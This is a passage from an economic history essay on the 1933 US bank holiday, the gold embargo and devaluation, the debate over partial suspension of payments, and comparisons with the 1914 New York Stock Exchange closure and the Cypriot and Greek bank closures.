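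The Supreme Court upheld this in 1935 by five votes to four. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, an investor with a $22.50 interest coupon from a railway bond demanded $38.10. The Court held that private contracts could not limit Congress's power over money. In *Perry v. United States*, the owner of a $10,000 federal bond demanded $16,931.25. The Court held that Congress had no right to break the government's own promise, but awarded him nothing extra because he had not shown an actual loss. Part of the reasoning was that, even if the government had paid him in gold, the earlier restrictions would have barred him from keeping or exporting it.

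### How far the dollar fell

Wigmore writes that Roosevelt had devalued the dollar by almost 60 percent by the end of July 1933, but his own exchange rates contradict this. The pound rose from $3.43 to $4.64, so a dollar bought 26 percent less sterling (1 − 3.43 ÷ 4.64). The French franc rose from 3.93 to 5.46 cents, so the dollar fell 28 percent against it.

France was still on the gold standard, so the franc rate also gives an approximate market price for gold. By that measure, gold was worth about $28.70 an ounce in July, well below the $35 Wigmore reports for that month. Even the full change from $20.67 to $35 reduced the dollar's gold value by only 41 percent. Wigmore may have confused the percentage lost with the percentage that remained, since the new dollar contained 59 percent as much gold as the old one.

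Wigmore's later article with the economist Peter Temin reports that the dollar fell 30 to 45 percent against the currencies of most trading partners by July, and 13 percent against Canada's. The higher figures in that range probably measure the rise in the dollar price of foreign currencies, which was 35 percent for the pound and 39 percent for the franc. The devaluation was large by any of these measures, so the error does not undermine Wigmore's argument about the devaluation's effects.

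### What ended the run

Wigmore thinks the other explanations for the calm in March are too weak. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation had authorised only $15 million in new bank capital by the end of the month, and New York Reserve Bank officials said that judging their district's banks was impossible. But the gold restrictions took effect at once and applied to almost every depositor. Once Americans could no longer demand gold, the largest immediate claim on it was about $600 million in foreign deposits, against reserves of $3.7 billion.

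In *Panic and confidence* (2024), Eric Rauchway objects that people returned their gold just as the devaluation they supposedly feared was beginning. He quotes Roosevelt telling reporters on 8 March that a "managed currency" ought to be part of the permanent system, but Roosevelt said this off the record, so most depositors could not have known about it. Rauchway also notes that New York's gold rose fastest between the inauguration on 4 March and the radio address on 12 March. But $281 million of that rise came between 7 and 8 March, when the Board was making other Reserve Banks lend to New York, so most of that amount was probably gold moving within the System.

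The national figures support Rauchway better. The public and the banks returned $630 million in gold coin and certificates between 4 and 31 March, before the order to surrender gold. This was twice the amount that had gone into circulation since the end of January, so some people must have given up gold they had held since before the crisis.

Restored trust was probably not the only reason people returned currency to the banks. Gold made up 18 percent of the currency that people demanded in the panic but 53 percent of what had come back by 5 April. If trust were the only reason, people should have returned notes about as readily as gold. The difference suggests that the embargo and the lists of names put special pressure on gold hoarders, although some people may have exchanged their gold for notes.

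The embargo ended the run on the dollar by making it almost impossible. It also made it easier for the Reserve Banks to support the reopened banks, because people could not demand gold for the money the Reserve Banks lent. But it gave nobody a reason to exchange notes for a bank deposit, since people could no longer get gold for either. They needed to believe their bank was safe before they would deposit their notes. Devaluation came too late to explain the return of deposits. Two-thirds of the hoarded currency was back by 29 March, and the dollar did not start to float until 18 April.

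### Whether the closure served other ends

Roosevelt kept control of gold after the banks reopened, which raises the question of whether he used the panic to get it. Wigmore sees the bank holiday as the first step in a series of New Deal policies. With gold payments stopped, Roosevelt could let the dollar fall without speculators draining the reserves first. His remark about a permanent managed currency, made two days after he closed the banks, shows that he was already thinking beyond the emergency. On 10 March he told reporters that normal banking would return except for gold, on which he was "keeping [his] finger."

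The case against this view is that the panic alone was reason enough for everything Roosevelt did in the first week. Hoover had also proposed controls on gold withdrawals and foreign exchange, and his officials drafted the proclamation that Roosevelt signed. The New York Reserve Bank was ready to stop gold payments without either president. Wigmore reports that Ogden Mills and Arthur Ballantine had worked out a devaluation plan while at Hoover's Treasury, so people outside Roosevelt's circle had also considered devaluation.

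There is no good evidence that Roosevelt closed the banks to devalue the dollar. The later measures are harder to justify as a response to the panic. When he ordered people to surrender their gold on 5 April, most of the hoarded currency had already returned and the Federal Reserve System's reserves were at their highest since the autumn of 1931. The order could still guard against another run, but it also ensured that the government rather than private owners would gain when the price of gold rose. Congress authorised devaluation and cancelled the gold clauses in separate laws, so Roosevelt did not rely on his emergency powers for the whole policy. Even so, Americans could not freely own gold again until the end of 1974.

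### What began the recovery

The end of the run did not by itself revive the economy. Temin and Wigmore (1988), in *The End of One Big Deflation*, argue that recovery began because devaluation convinced people that the government had abandoned its old policy of letting prices fall. The United States held a third of the world's gold and, with the embargo in place, was under no market pressure to devalue, so its decision to do so clearly signaled a change in policy. People who expect higher prices have reason to buy sooner, whether a firm ordering machinery or a family buying a car.

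Temin and Wigmore also describe a direct effect of devaluation through farming. Cotton and grain traded on world markets, so their dollar prices rose as the dollar fell. Farmers spent some of the extra income on cars, which required steel. Comparing states, they found that a dollar of farm income was associated with about four times as many car sales in 1933 as a dollar of other income. By the third quarter, American production of investment goods was 158 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with increases of 13 to 43 percent in six European countries.

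Their monthly figures for industrial production show how abruptly the change came.

| Month (1933) | Change in industrial production |
|---|---|
| February | −2 percent |
| March | −5 percent |
| April | +7 percent |
| May | +16 percent |
| June | +14 percent |
| July | +10 percent |
| August | −5 percent |

The April rise only returned production to about its January level, so the reopening of the banks could account for much of it. Car production jumped 42 percent in April, but it had fallen 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March, when Detroit had no normal banking. Car production did not pass its December level until June. Devaluation is a more convincing explanation for the growth from May to July, because the end of a one-week closure could hardly have produced it.

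Share prices followed a similar pattern. The Dow Jones index, which had risen 15 percent over the closure, rose another 76 percent between 15 April and July. When, in July, Roosevelt ordered the Federal Reserve to support the dollar, the index fell from 108 to 88 in four days.

Jalil and Rua (2016), in *Inflation Expectations in the Recovery from the Great Depression*, tested whether people came to expect higher prices. No surveys of inflation expectations existed in 1933, so they read newspapers and business forecasts. In five major newspapers, the number of articles mentioning inflation more than tripled between January and April. All six forecasters they studied predicted inflation at some point in the second quarter.

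They then identified five events between April and July that newspapers thought made inflation more likely, including the departure from gold on 19 April and Roosevelt's rejection of a plan to stabilise the dollar on 19 June. On these days, share prices rose by an average of 5 percent and the dollar fell by an average of 2 percent. If shares normally varied by 3.45 percent a day, the higher of Silber's two estimates, an average daily rise of 5 percent over five days would be very unlikely by chance (5 ÷ (3.45 ÷ √5) = 3.2 standard errors). This evidence is weaker because newspapers might have treated an event as important partly because the market had moved.

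Jalil and Rua also say that until April, people generally expected Roosevelt's policies to resemble Hoover's. This seems to conflict with Wigmore's claim that fear of devaluation drained New York's gold in February. Both can be right, because a small chance of a 69 percent gain was enough to make people buy gold, and most people could still be surprised by the devaluation.

Newer research makes the farm effect look more important. Hausman, Rhode and Wieland (2019), in *Recovery from the Great Depression*, found that the effect was stronger in counties where farmers had more debt. An earlier version of the study suggested that it might explain 30 percent or more of the spring recovery, according to the University of Michigan's *Joshua Hausman and Paul Rhode Release Study on the Recovery*. The national estimate depends on assumptions about how much more of an extra dollar farmers spent than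 other people did. Hausman and colleagues warn that 1933 is therefore a limited guide to what a similar monetary policy change would do elsewhere.

Devaluation may also have needed government borrowing to produce the recovery. Jacobson, Leeper and Preston (2016) point out in *Recovery of 1933* that Britain and France saw their currencies fall by similar amounts when they left gold, but their prices and output did not rise as America's did. They credit Roosevelt's emergency deficits, which he financed without promising higher taxes later. Federal debt grew at a yearly rate of 18 percent for the rest of 1933, three times as fast as in the previous three years. The deficits could explain why the recovery lasted, but much of the new spending came too late to explain the surge between April and July. Leaving gold made the deficits easier to sustain, because the government no longer needed enough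 gold to honour its debts at the old price.

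## The argument that a partial suspension would have been better

The bank holiday ended the panic, but Friedman and Schwartz (1965), in *The Course of Money, Income, Prices, Velocity, and Interest Rates*, thought it was nearly as harmful as the panic itself. Eight times between 1814 and 1907, American banks had stopped or limited cash withdrawals but stayed open. Their customers could still pay one another by check, and the banks kept lending. Friedman and Schwartz knew of no earlier case in which many banks had closed completely even for a day. They thought a partial suspension like the earlier ones, if made in 1930, would almost certainly have prevented the waves of bank failures that followed, including those of 1933.

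### How banks rationed cash in 1907

In October 1907 depositors ran on several New York banks and trust companies. On 22 October they ran on the Knickerbocker Trust Company, the city's third-largest trust. The New York Clearing House, whose members included most of the city's banks, met on 26 October, after a five-day delay that Federal Reserve History's *The Panic of 1907* calls unusual. It agreed to issue loan certificates, which members would accept from one another in place of cash, and its members began to limit cash withdrawals the same day.

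*How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) describes the certificates in detail. Suppose a bank owes other members 60 after the day's check clearing and wants to keep its cash.

1. The bank pledges loans or bonds with a market value of 80 to a Clearing House committee.
2. The committee lends it up to 75 percent of that value, or 60, in certificates. The bank pays 6 percent interest a year on them.
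3. The bank gives the certificates to the members it owes, and they can use them to settle their own debts.
4. When the bank has cash again, it redeems the certificates and gets its collateral back.

If a borrowing bank failed and its collateral did not cover the debt, the surviving members shared the loss in proportion to their capital. Members had little choice about taking part. When the Chemical National Bank refused to accept certificates, the Clearing House suspended it for three months.

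In 1907 the committee was stricter than the rules required, issuing $101 million in certificates against $151.7 million of collateral, or about 67 cents on the dollar. The amount outstanding peaked at $88 million on 16 December, according to Runkel (2022) in *United States*.

New York's certificates circulated only among banks. Customers could instead get certified checks, which other banks would credit to an account but nobody had to cash. People who needed notes or coin had to buy them at a premium that peaked at 5 percent, when $21 in certified checks bought $20 in cash. The premium was mostly between 2 and 3 percent in early November and below 2 percent in early December. It had disappeared by the time the banks resumed cash payments on 4 January 1908, ten weeks after limiting them.

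The premium also helped end the shortage, because gold counted as cash. At official values, the gold that one British pound could buy was worth about $4.87. With a 4 percent premium, it was worth $5.06 in New York checks, so a trader who paid $4.90 for the pound could still profit after shipping the gold across the Atlantic. By the end of November, more than $55 million in gold had arrived.

All of this was illegal, since a bank that refused to pay cash broke its contract with its depositors, but the authorities did not enforce the law. The Clearing House lost nothing on its certificates.

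Even so, the restriction did harm. According to *The Transmission of the Financial Crisis in 1907*, the panic had hardly affected the interior of the country until New York's banks limited cash payments. Banks elsewhere then could not withdraw their New York reserves, and clearing houses in other cities imposed their own limits. Banks also charged for sending money to other parts of the country. Some employers paid wages in substitutes for cash. The Society of Paper Money Collectors' *Panic Scrip Issues of 1893, 1907 and 1914* describes immigrant workers who went on strike because they feared being cheated, and Cleveland banks that printed explanations on their checks in six languages.

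Friedman and Schwartz count the recession of 1907–08 among the most severe before 1929. It is hard to say how much of the lost output the restriction caused, because the panic and the fall in lending would have hurt business anyway. *Close but Not a Central Bank* and *Past, Present and Policy* both conclude that the certificates gave only limited relief. Runkel notes that some critics thought the banks restricted cash for longer than necessary.

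### Why banks did not do the same in 1930

In November 1930, 256 banks failed, and 352 more failed in December. Banks were selling bonds and calling in loans to raise money, which lowered the value of every other bank's assets. Friedman and Schwartz argue that before 1913 the large city banks would probably have responded to such failures by jointly limiting cash withdrawals. Each bank could then have stopped the sales and loan calls.

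Friedman and Schwartz give two reasons why the Federal Reserve's existence prevented banks from restricting payments. Strong banks had usually led such restrictions, but they now worried less about a panic because they could borrow from a Reserve Bank. Bankers also assumed that the new system had made restrictions unnecessary. The Federal Reserve then failed to supply enough cash to take the place of restrictions. Friedman and Schwartz would have preferred it to buy bonds on a large scale, and they claim only that the old restrictions would have been much better than what happened.

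Friedman and Schwartz's main example is the Bank of United States, an ordinary New York bank despite its name, which failed on 11 December 1930 with more than $200 million in deposits. It eventually paid 83.5 percent of what it owed, even though its assets had to be sold in the worst years of the Depression. They think it might have reopened, as the Knickerbocker Trust Company did in 1908.

This example is ambiguous. The Clearing House banks had agreed to put $30 million into a rescue merger but withdrew at the last moment, although the state's banking superintendent, who considered the bank solvent, warned them that its closing would force at least ten other banks to close. Friedman and Schwartz see this as a sign that strong banks no longer felt responsible for weak ones. But the bankers may have thought it was a bad bank, in which case they might not have agreed to support it in a joint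 suspension either.

The directors of the New York Reserve Bank discussed the idea in December 1931. One of them, who ran the department store Lord & Taylor, suggested that banks could stop paying cash, as in 1907, and still carry on business. A Reserve Bank official replied that the banks of 1907 had been solvent but short of currency, whereas those of 1931 had currency but might become insolvent by paying it out. Friedman and Schwartz answer that the banks were at risk of insolvency because they were all selling assets to raise cash, and that restricting cash payments would have stopped the selling. Their argument is convincing for banks whose bonds had fallen in price because other banks were selling them, but it doesn't apply to banks whose borrowers had gone bankrupt.

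### Whether the closures caused the panic

Selgin's criticism is about the state closures of February and March 1933. In his Cato Institute essay, he follows Fuller in arguing that bankers and governors panicked before depositors did. On 2 March a crowd lined up to withdraw money from the Howard Savings Institution in Newark, New Jersey. According to Selgin, they wanted their savings out before the governor declared a holiday, which they expected him to do, and did not think the bank was broke.

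Selgin also cites a statistical study by Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason (2003), which tried to separate failures caused by banks' own weakness from those caused by panic. They found that the crisis that began in January 1933 was the only one of the Depression's banking crises in which a nationwide panic seemed to matter much. This suggests that many of the banks under pressure were not the weakest ones. Calomiris and Mason caution that their result may reflect fear of devaluation instead.

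Even if Selgin is right about depositors, partial limits might not have kept them calm. He reports that after Michigan closed its banks, two more governors declared holidays and 17 let their banks limit withdrawals. Most of these measures were partial, but they still gave people in other states reason to withdraw their money. The New York restriction of 1907 had spread trouble to the interior in much the same way.

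Selgin calls the national closure perhaps the greatest achievement of Roosevelt's first term. He argues that its main purpose was to protect the Federal Reserve's gold, since the states had already stopped most withdrawals from ordinary banks. According to a review published by the Hoover Institution, he also credits the departure from gold with helping the recovery in his book *False Dawn* (2025). He objects to closing banks state by state, because depositors in the next state took each closure as a warning.

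### When the promise of a freeze prevents a run

Economic theory helps explain why a limit on withdrawals might calm depositors in one case and frighten them in another. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model in which a bank can prevent a run by promising in advance to suspend payments.

Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1 in a bank, which holds $30 in cash and $70 in loans. The loans will bring in $77 next year, but would sell for only $35 now. Thirty of the depositors need their money at once, and the other 70 can wait. The bank announces that it will pay the first 30 people who ask and nobody else until next year.

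The bank will never have to sell its loans, so those who wait will share 77 and get 1.10 each, however many people line up today. That is more than the 1 they could withdraw now, so only the 30 people who need money come to the bank, and it never has to suspend payments.

This depends on the bank knowing how many people need cash. If 40 do, 10 of them go without. The loans also have to be good. If they would bring in only 60 next year, those who waited would get about 0.86 each, and everyone would try to be among the first 30.

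In 2009, Huberto Ennis and Todd Keister added that officials may not keep to a strict freeze once a run has started. Suppose all 100 depositors rush to the bank and line up in random order. On average, only nine of the 30 people it pays will need the money, and the other 21 who need it will be unable to pay their rent.

Officials will want to make exceptions for depositors who cannot wait for their money. To pay them 21, the bank has to sell loans with a face value of 42 at half price. The remaining 28 in loans will bring in 30.8 next year, or 0.63 for each of the remaining 49 depositors. Depositors who expect officials to give in will want to withdraw 1 now, even if they could have waited, so expecting a humane but badly timed freeze can start the run.

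The savers in Newark had a simpler motive, since anyone who might need money during a closure has reason to withdraw it beforehand. A partial suspension can also prompt withdrawals. Gorton and Tallman report that when New York's banks began to refuse cash in August 1893, the news encouraged customers to get cash while they could. But those customers had less to lose by waiting than customers facing a full closure, because they could still pay by check.

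Roosevelt's proclamation avoided this problem by taking effect overnight, and a national partial suspension could have started in the same way.

### Whether it could have worked in March 1933

By then the states already had a partial suspension of sorts, but the limits differed by state and sometimes by bank. Silber thinks the national closure was valuable mainly because it replaced this confusion with a single policy. Roosevelt could also have set a single policy by limiting cash withdrawals nationally. His legal case would have been stronger, because the 1917 Act clearly covered hoarding.

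The bigger problem was insolvency. When banks are open and clear checks, a depositor who distrusts one bank can write a check on it and deposit the check in another. The weak bank then owes the strong one, and if it cannot pay in cash, the strong bank has to accept certificates.

In 1884, when there was no general suspension, the New York Clearing House lent certificates to the Metropolitan National Bank so that it could reopen. The bank's deposits still fell from $7.4 million to $1.7 million in two weeks, and it later went out of business, though the certificates were eventually repaid in full. In 1933, strong banks would have had to take the same lending risk on thousands of banks, many of which had been losing money for three years.

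Friedman and Schwartz accept that the banks' capital was badly depleted by 1933, but they blame the closure for further failures. They note that more than 5,000 banks that were still operating when it began did not reopen when it ended, and that over 2,000 of those never did. But officials kept many of these banks shut because they thought them unsound, and some would have failed anyway, so the figures don't measure how many banks a partial suspension would have saved.

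Partial suspensions also dealt with weak banks differently from the 1933 holiday. During a panic, the New York Clearing House stopped publishing figures for individual members and released only their combined totals, so that depositors could not tell which banks to run on. It examined doubtful banks in private. *How Banking Panics Worked Before the Fed* quotes Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, as saying that the strongest banks led in deciding whether a bank facing a run was sound.

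In October 1907 the Clearing House examined the Mercantile National Bank in one evening and declared it solvent at midnight. It then required all the directors to resign in return for more help. So a partial suspension did not rule out sorting sound banks from unsound ones. But the Clearing House had only 53 members that year, and Gorton and Tallman found 13 such examinations in five panics. It also made mistakes, such as passing the New Amsterdam National Bank in October, which closed the following January. Nobody could have sorted 18,000 banks this way while they were all open for business.

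Gold flows were the other difference from 1907. In 1907, a 4 percent premium on cash attracted gold from Europe because traders expected the dollar to keep its value. In March 1933, people who expected devaluation would not have sold their gold for so small a gain. Limits on withdrawals from commercial banks also would not have stopped foreign central banks from claiming gold at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

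Roosevelt would therefore have had to stop gold payments as well. On 3 March, George Harrison of the New York Reserve Bank considered doing this without a bank holiday, but thought it would probably cause a run on banks across the country. A simultaneous limit on cash withdrawals could have contained such a run. Banks operated without paying out gold from 13 March, so the gold embargo did not require them to be shut.

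A national limit on cash combined with a gold embargo was possible, and it would have spared people with money in sound banks a week without checks or loans. But it would have left the unsound banks open, and their depositors would have kept trying to move money out by check. Officials would have had to keep the limits until they had dealt with those banks. In 1907, with far fewer bad banks, the restriction on cash lasted ten weeks. In 1933, banks with 90 percent of the country's banking resources were operating normally again, apart from gold, by the tenth day.

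## Closures in New York 1914, Cyprus 2013 and Greece 2015

In the summer of 1914 the United States faced a loss of gold and a possible run on its banks, as it would in 1933. The government kept the banks open, while the New York Stock Exchange stayed shut. Cyprus closed its banks for nearly two weeks in March 2013, and Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015. Cyprus and Greece both kept restrictions in place for years. Money returned to Greek banks much more slowly than it had to American banks in 1933.

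### New York, 1914

When war broke out in Europe, foreigners owned more than $4 billion of American railway stocks and bonds, and the British held about $3 billion of this. Foreign owners could sell these securities in New York and exchange the dollars for gold. Silber (2007), in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*, calculates that if the British had sold only 5 percent of their holdings and taken gold, New York's banks would have lost about half their reserves. Gold was already leaving because the pound had reached $4.92 in the last week of July, and above about $4.88, shipping gold to pay a British debt was cheaper than buying pounds.

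On the morning of Friday 31 July, minutes before trading was due to start, the Exchange's governing committee voted to close. Its president, Noble, insisted in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* (1915) that nobody outside had forced or helped it to decide. *Birth of the Federal Reserve* (Silber 2003) cites the autobiography of the Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, who recalled suggesting the closure through the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. at half past nine. Noble and McAdoo both had reason to claim the decision as their own. Brokers had been urging Noble since the previous evening to close the Exchange, so the committee might well have voted the same way without McAdoo.

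The Exchange also suspended delivery of about $100 million of shares sold the day before, because many buyers could not have borrowed the money to pay for them. Exchanges in other cities closed too, auctioneers agreed not to sell securities, and most newspapers agreed not to print prices regularly. Noble's committee asked lenders to keep valuing shares at their 30 July prices. That way, a broker who had borrowed against shares would not have to repay the loan just because someone had sold the same shares cheaply in the street.

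The banks never stopped paying out cash. A 1908 law, passed after the panic of 1907, let national banks pledge securities or business loans in exchange for newly printed banknotes. Congress widened the scheme on 4 August 1914. People could spend the notes anywhere in the country, and banks paid a tax on them while they circulated. Banks issued about $386 million, less than a quarter of the maximum, according to Fulmer's *Aldrich-Vreeland Emergency Currency during the Crisis of 1914* (2022). Many of Roosevelt's advisers took the scheme as their model for the emergency currency of 1933.

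The notes probably helped greatly to prevent a panic. From August to October 1914 the money supply grew at an annual rate of 9.8 percent, whereas in the last three months of 1907 it had shrunk at 11.6 percent. Silber thinks the scheme was more dependable than Federal Reserve lending in 1930 because banks could decide when they needed notes, while Federal Reserve officials could refuse to lend. But New York's banks also used clearinghouse certificates to pay one another, as in 1907, and the closure of the Exchange kept some gold from leaving. Jacobson and Tallman (2014), in *Liquidity Provision during the Crisis of 1914*, describe the episode as a panic avoided and study the notes and certificates together.

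Neither the notes nor the closure could pay American debts in Europe, so the country needed to export more. In September McAdoo set up a federal bureau to insure ships and cargoes against war risks, so that American cotton and wheat could reach European buyers. By mid-November exports had risen enough to bring the pound below $4.90, the price above which shipping gold was then worthwhile, and gold stopped leaving. Early leaders of the Federal Reserve claimed that the opening of the Reserve Banks had ended the panic. This is hard to believe, because the banks opened on 16 November, a few days after the pound had fallen.

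The Exchange reopened in stages:

- Bonds returned to the trading floor on 28 November.
- Shares not widely held in Europe followed on 12 December.
- All other shares followed on 15 December, after trading in them through the Exchange's clearing house had grown too heavy for its staff.

Brokers had settled nearly all the suspended trades by 22 September, so old debts did not delay the reopening. The Exchange set minimum prices, on average two or three points below the last July prices, and abolished them on 1 April 1915.

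Many people lost their jobs because of the long closure. A committee that found work for Wall Street employees received more than 1,700 applications, and by May 1915 it had placed about 700 people in permanent jobs.

### The market in New Street

By 11 August a few men had begun trading shares in New Street, behind the Exchange. One of Noble's colleagues said the market seemed to consist of "four boys and a dog." The market grew to about 35 brokers, who dealt only for cash. They traded between 8,000 and 12,000 shares on an average day that autumn, compared with about 250,000 a day in the same shares before the closure.

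The Exchange forbade its members to trade there. Some still helped the street brokers by handling their deliveries, until the Exchange banned that too. On 12 August it gave members a legal alternative by letting them trade through its clearing house at or above the prices of 30 July. A few read the rule that members "may" send their orders there as also allowing private trades, so the committee changed "may" to "must".

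The clearing house was little use to a seller when shares were worth less than on 30 July, because nobody would pay the official minimum. Silber (2003), in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, found price quotations from New Street among the Exchange's records. The quotations came from the *Morning Telegraph*, a paper about theatre and horse racing that did not depend on Wall Street for its news. For the average share, New Street sellers asked less than the 30 July price on 64 percent of days.

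In Silber's figures for 71 shares, New Street prices were close to their 30 July level in late August, about 2.5 percent below it in September and nearly 9 percent below it in late October, when the war news was bad. These discounts were far smaller than the 30 or 40 percent that refugees in Belgium accepted for their securities, to which *The Wall Street Journal* compared New Street's prices. The gap between buying and selling prices averaged 2.47 percent in New Street, compared with 1.34 percent on the Exchange before it closed.

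Silber concludes that prices probably would not have fallen very much if the Exchange had opened on 31 July. He also cites the smaller Consolidated Stock Exchange, which opened for half an hour that morning. Of the six stocks traded there, two rose, two fell and two did not change, but this is weak evidence because only a few hundred shares of each changed hands. The New Street quotations begin on 25 August, more than three weeks after the worst of the panic. European owners could hardly sell there, and buyers knew it, so the closure may have held prices up. The New Street quotations are much better evidence that the danger of a collapse had passed by September. Bender and Schneider (2014), in *More News from New Street*, have since added prices from other weeks and connect the recovery in prices with growing confidence among investors.

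Silber argues that the Exchange stayed shut until December because McAdoo wanted to protect the country's gold until the Reserve Banks were safely open. The New Street market made it easier to keep the Exchange closed because people who urgently needed to sell could do so there, and most of the pressure to reopen came from brokers. Noble worried about New Street all autumn but decided afterwards that it had done more good than harm. He had called it a safety valve, as long as it stayed small and the newspapers did not advertise it.

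### Cyprus, 2013

Cypriot banks had assets worth about six and a half times the country's yearly output. In 2012 a write-down of Greek government debt cost them more than €4 billion. The banks and the government together needed about €17 billion, roughly a year's output, according to *Crisis in Cyprus*, a history published by the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund. The International Monetary Fund warned that Cyprus could never repay so much, and the euro area's finance ministers limited the loan to €10 billion. Much of the rest had to come from the banks' creditors, who were mostly depositors because the banks had sold few bonds.

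Michaelides (2014), in *What Happened in Cyprus?*, blames the Cypriot crisis on weak bank management, bad political decisions and the crisis in Greece. The immediate cause of the closure was the European Central Bank's (ECB's) threat to stop the emergency lending that kept the banks going. Michael Sarris, the finance minister, recalled being told in March that without a deal the banks would have to close and could not reopen.

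Early on Saturday 16 March the ministers agreed a plan that included a 6.75 percent levy on deposits, even in accounts below €100,000, which European rules were supposed to insure in full. Cypriot officials described the levy as 18 months' interest, but it suggested that a government could bypass deposit insurance by calling the loss a tax. On Monday shares in European banks fell by more than 2 percent. On Tuesday the Cypriot parliament rejected the levy with no votes in favour.

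The banks had stayed shut after the weekend, so insured customers could not run on them while the politicians looked for another plan. Sarris went to Moscow to ask for help but got none. On 25 March the ministers accepted new terms that spared depositors with less than €100,000 and put the losses on larger ones. Cyprus Popular Bank, known as Laiki, closed permanently, and its liquidation still appeared to be unfinished in 2021.

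The other banks reopened on 28 March with limits on withdrawals and on moving money. The rules protected the kinds of payment that businesses could not do without, much as the American Treasury's exceptions had done in 1933. The government then removed the limits step by step as it met conditions set out in advance. Paolo Fioretti, who coordinated the rescue fund's work on Cyprus, thinks this timetable persuaded people that the controls would end. The last controls on sending money abroad ended on 6 April 2015, after two years.

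The ESM judges that the controls did less damage than expected. It has an interest in that conclusion because it lent Cyprus most of the bailout money, but *Banking Crises, Bail-Ins and Money Holdings* (Brown, Evangelou and Stix, 2018) provides some independent support. The paper found that, in the medium term, households that had lost deposits were no less confident than others and did not plan to hold more cash. That comparison would not show any loss of confidence that all households shared.

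The banks' condition improved more slowly than public confidence. About half of all their loans eventually went bad. Cyprus's cooperative bank received €1.5 billion under the programme and then needed more state aid. The government broke it up in 2018.

### Greece, 2015

Greek depositors had months of warning, as a new government spent the first half of 2015 arguing with its foreign lenders. Starting in November 2014, households and firms withdrew about €41 billion, roughly a quarter of their deposits, according to National Bank of Greece's *Pre-emptive actions by the household and business sectors limit the recessionary impact*. The banks replaced the money with emergency loans from the Bank of Greece, which needed the ECB's consent to lend. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras then called a referendum for 5 July on the lenders' terms. On Sunday 28 June, the ECB refused to raise the limit on the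 emergency loans, as Smith (2015) reported that day in *Greece shutters its banks after the ECB turns off the taps*. The government announced the same day that the banks would not open on Monday.

On paper, the Bank of Greece still had collateral. Its *Financial Statement* (2015) lists €158 billion of assets accepted for emergency lending at the end of June. The loans totaled €86.8 billion, according to a news report reposted by the blog The Greek Tragedy (2015). But many of those assets would have lost much of their value if the Greek government had defaulted, so the ECB's decision depended partly on the political negotiations.

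The Greek order covered electronic money firms and every bank in the country, including branches of foreign banks, and was to last until 6 July (Reed Smith's *Greek government imposes capital controls* (2015)). The stock exchange also closed. People could withdraw up to €60 a day from cash machines. According to Central Banking's *Greek banks shut for a week as ECB freezes emergency fund*, cards issued by foreign banks were exempt, which spared tourists.

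The banks stayed shut for three weeks and reopened on 20 July, after parliament had voted for the reforms that the lenders demanded and the ECB had agreed to lend more (Fortune's *Greece's banks will reopen next week as Draghi turns on the taps* (2015)). Customers could deposit checks and open their safe-deposit boxes, and could soon withdraw €420 once a week instead of queuing daily for the same total (DW's *Greek banks reopen with controls* (2015)). Most transfers were still forbidden, and Kahn noted in *Greece* that customers could hardly open an account or get a loan.

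DW reported one estimate that Greece's 2015 shutdown cost €3 billion. The economy did better than many had feared, partly because firms had prepared for controls by stocking up on imported supplies in the first half of the year, and many had cash outside the banks. Those cash withdrawals had also helped cause the closure.

The closure was meant to last nine days, but some of the limits outlasted it by more than four years. In July 2018 the governor of the Bank of Greece was still asking households to return their cash to the banks (in.gr's *Stournaras calls for return of deposits to banks* (2018)). That September the government abolished the limit on withdrawals inside Greece, by then €5,000 a month, but kept one on withdrawals abroad (GTP's *Greece Lifts Cash Withdrawal Restrictions* (2018)). The last restrictions ended at the start of September 2019, according to the Associated Press (2019).

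### Why money returned faster in 1933

Sixteen days after the first American banks reopened in 1933, the public had returned two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn. In the two weeks after Greek banks reopened, deposits rose by about €1 billion, an official told reporters (Stockwatch's *Greek bank deposits rise as capital raisings near, official says* (2015)). That was about 2 percent of the €41 billion withdrawn. Over July as a whole, Greek households withdrew more than they deposited, and deposits fell to €120.83 billion, the lowest since 2003, according to Greek Reporter.

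These percentages do not measure quite the same thing, because the American figure counts cash in people's hands, while some of the money that left Greek banks had gone abroad or into stocks of goods. But this mismatch is far too small to explain the difference. Greek deposits eventually recovered, growing for about nine years after July 2015 and passing €205 billion, according to To Vima's *BoG bank deposits slowly climbing back to historic high in 2009*.

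| Closure | Who could supply cash | What happened to the weak institutions before reopening | End of the last restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange, 1914 | Banks, using emergency notes | Brokers settled nearly all outstanding trades | April 1915 |
| American banks, 1933 | The Federal Reserve, using emergency notes | Officials sorted the banks, mostly from old reports | Normal banking for licensed banks from March 1933; free ownership of gold only at the end of 1974 |
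| Cypriot banks, 2013 | Emergency lending that needed the ECB's consent | One large bank closed, and large depositors took losses | April 2015 |
| Greek banks, 2015 | Emergency lending that needed the ECB's consent | A full review was due only in October | September 2019 |

Greece's main disadvantage was probably its currency. The United States could print the dollars that depositors wanted, but Greece could not print euros without the ECB's consent. If Greece had left the euro, the government might have converted bank deposits into a new and weaker currency, while the notes people held at home would still have been euros. If the new currency had then lost 40 percent of its value, a deposit of €1,000 would have been worth €600. A one-in-ten chance of that loss made the deposit worth €40 less than the same amount in cash. Americans in 1933 had no such reason to prefer notes to deposits.

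The withdrawal limit also discouraged deposits. Someone who put €1,000 in cash into a Greek bank could have needed three weekly withdrawals to get it all back. Licensed American banks, by contrast, paid out cash normally except to suspected hoarders.

Greek depositors also had less reason than American depositors in 1933 to trust the banks that reopened. The ECB was not due to finish reviewing the Greek banks' loans and testing how much capital they needed until mid-October, three months after the banks reopened. In 1933 US officials sorted the banks hastily, but they did so before reopening them and kept the doubtful ones shut. Before its banks reopened, Cyprus had also decided who would bear the losses, which may help explain why it could lift its controls in half the time Greece took, although it had no currency of its own either.

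A national currency does not guarantee a quick recovery. Argentina could print pesos, but many of its depositors had dollar accounts when it restricted withdrawals in 2001. The limits on current accounts lasted until late 2002 and those on fixed-term deposits until mid-2003, according to Heaphy's *Argentina* (2025).

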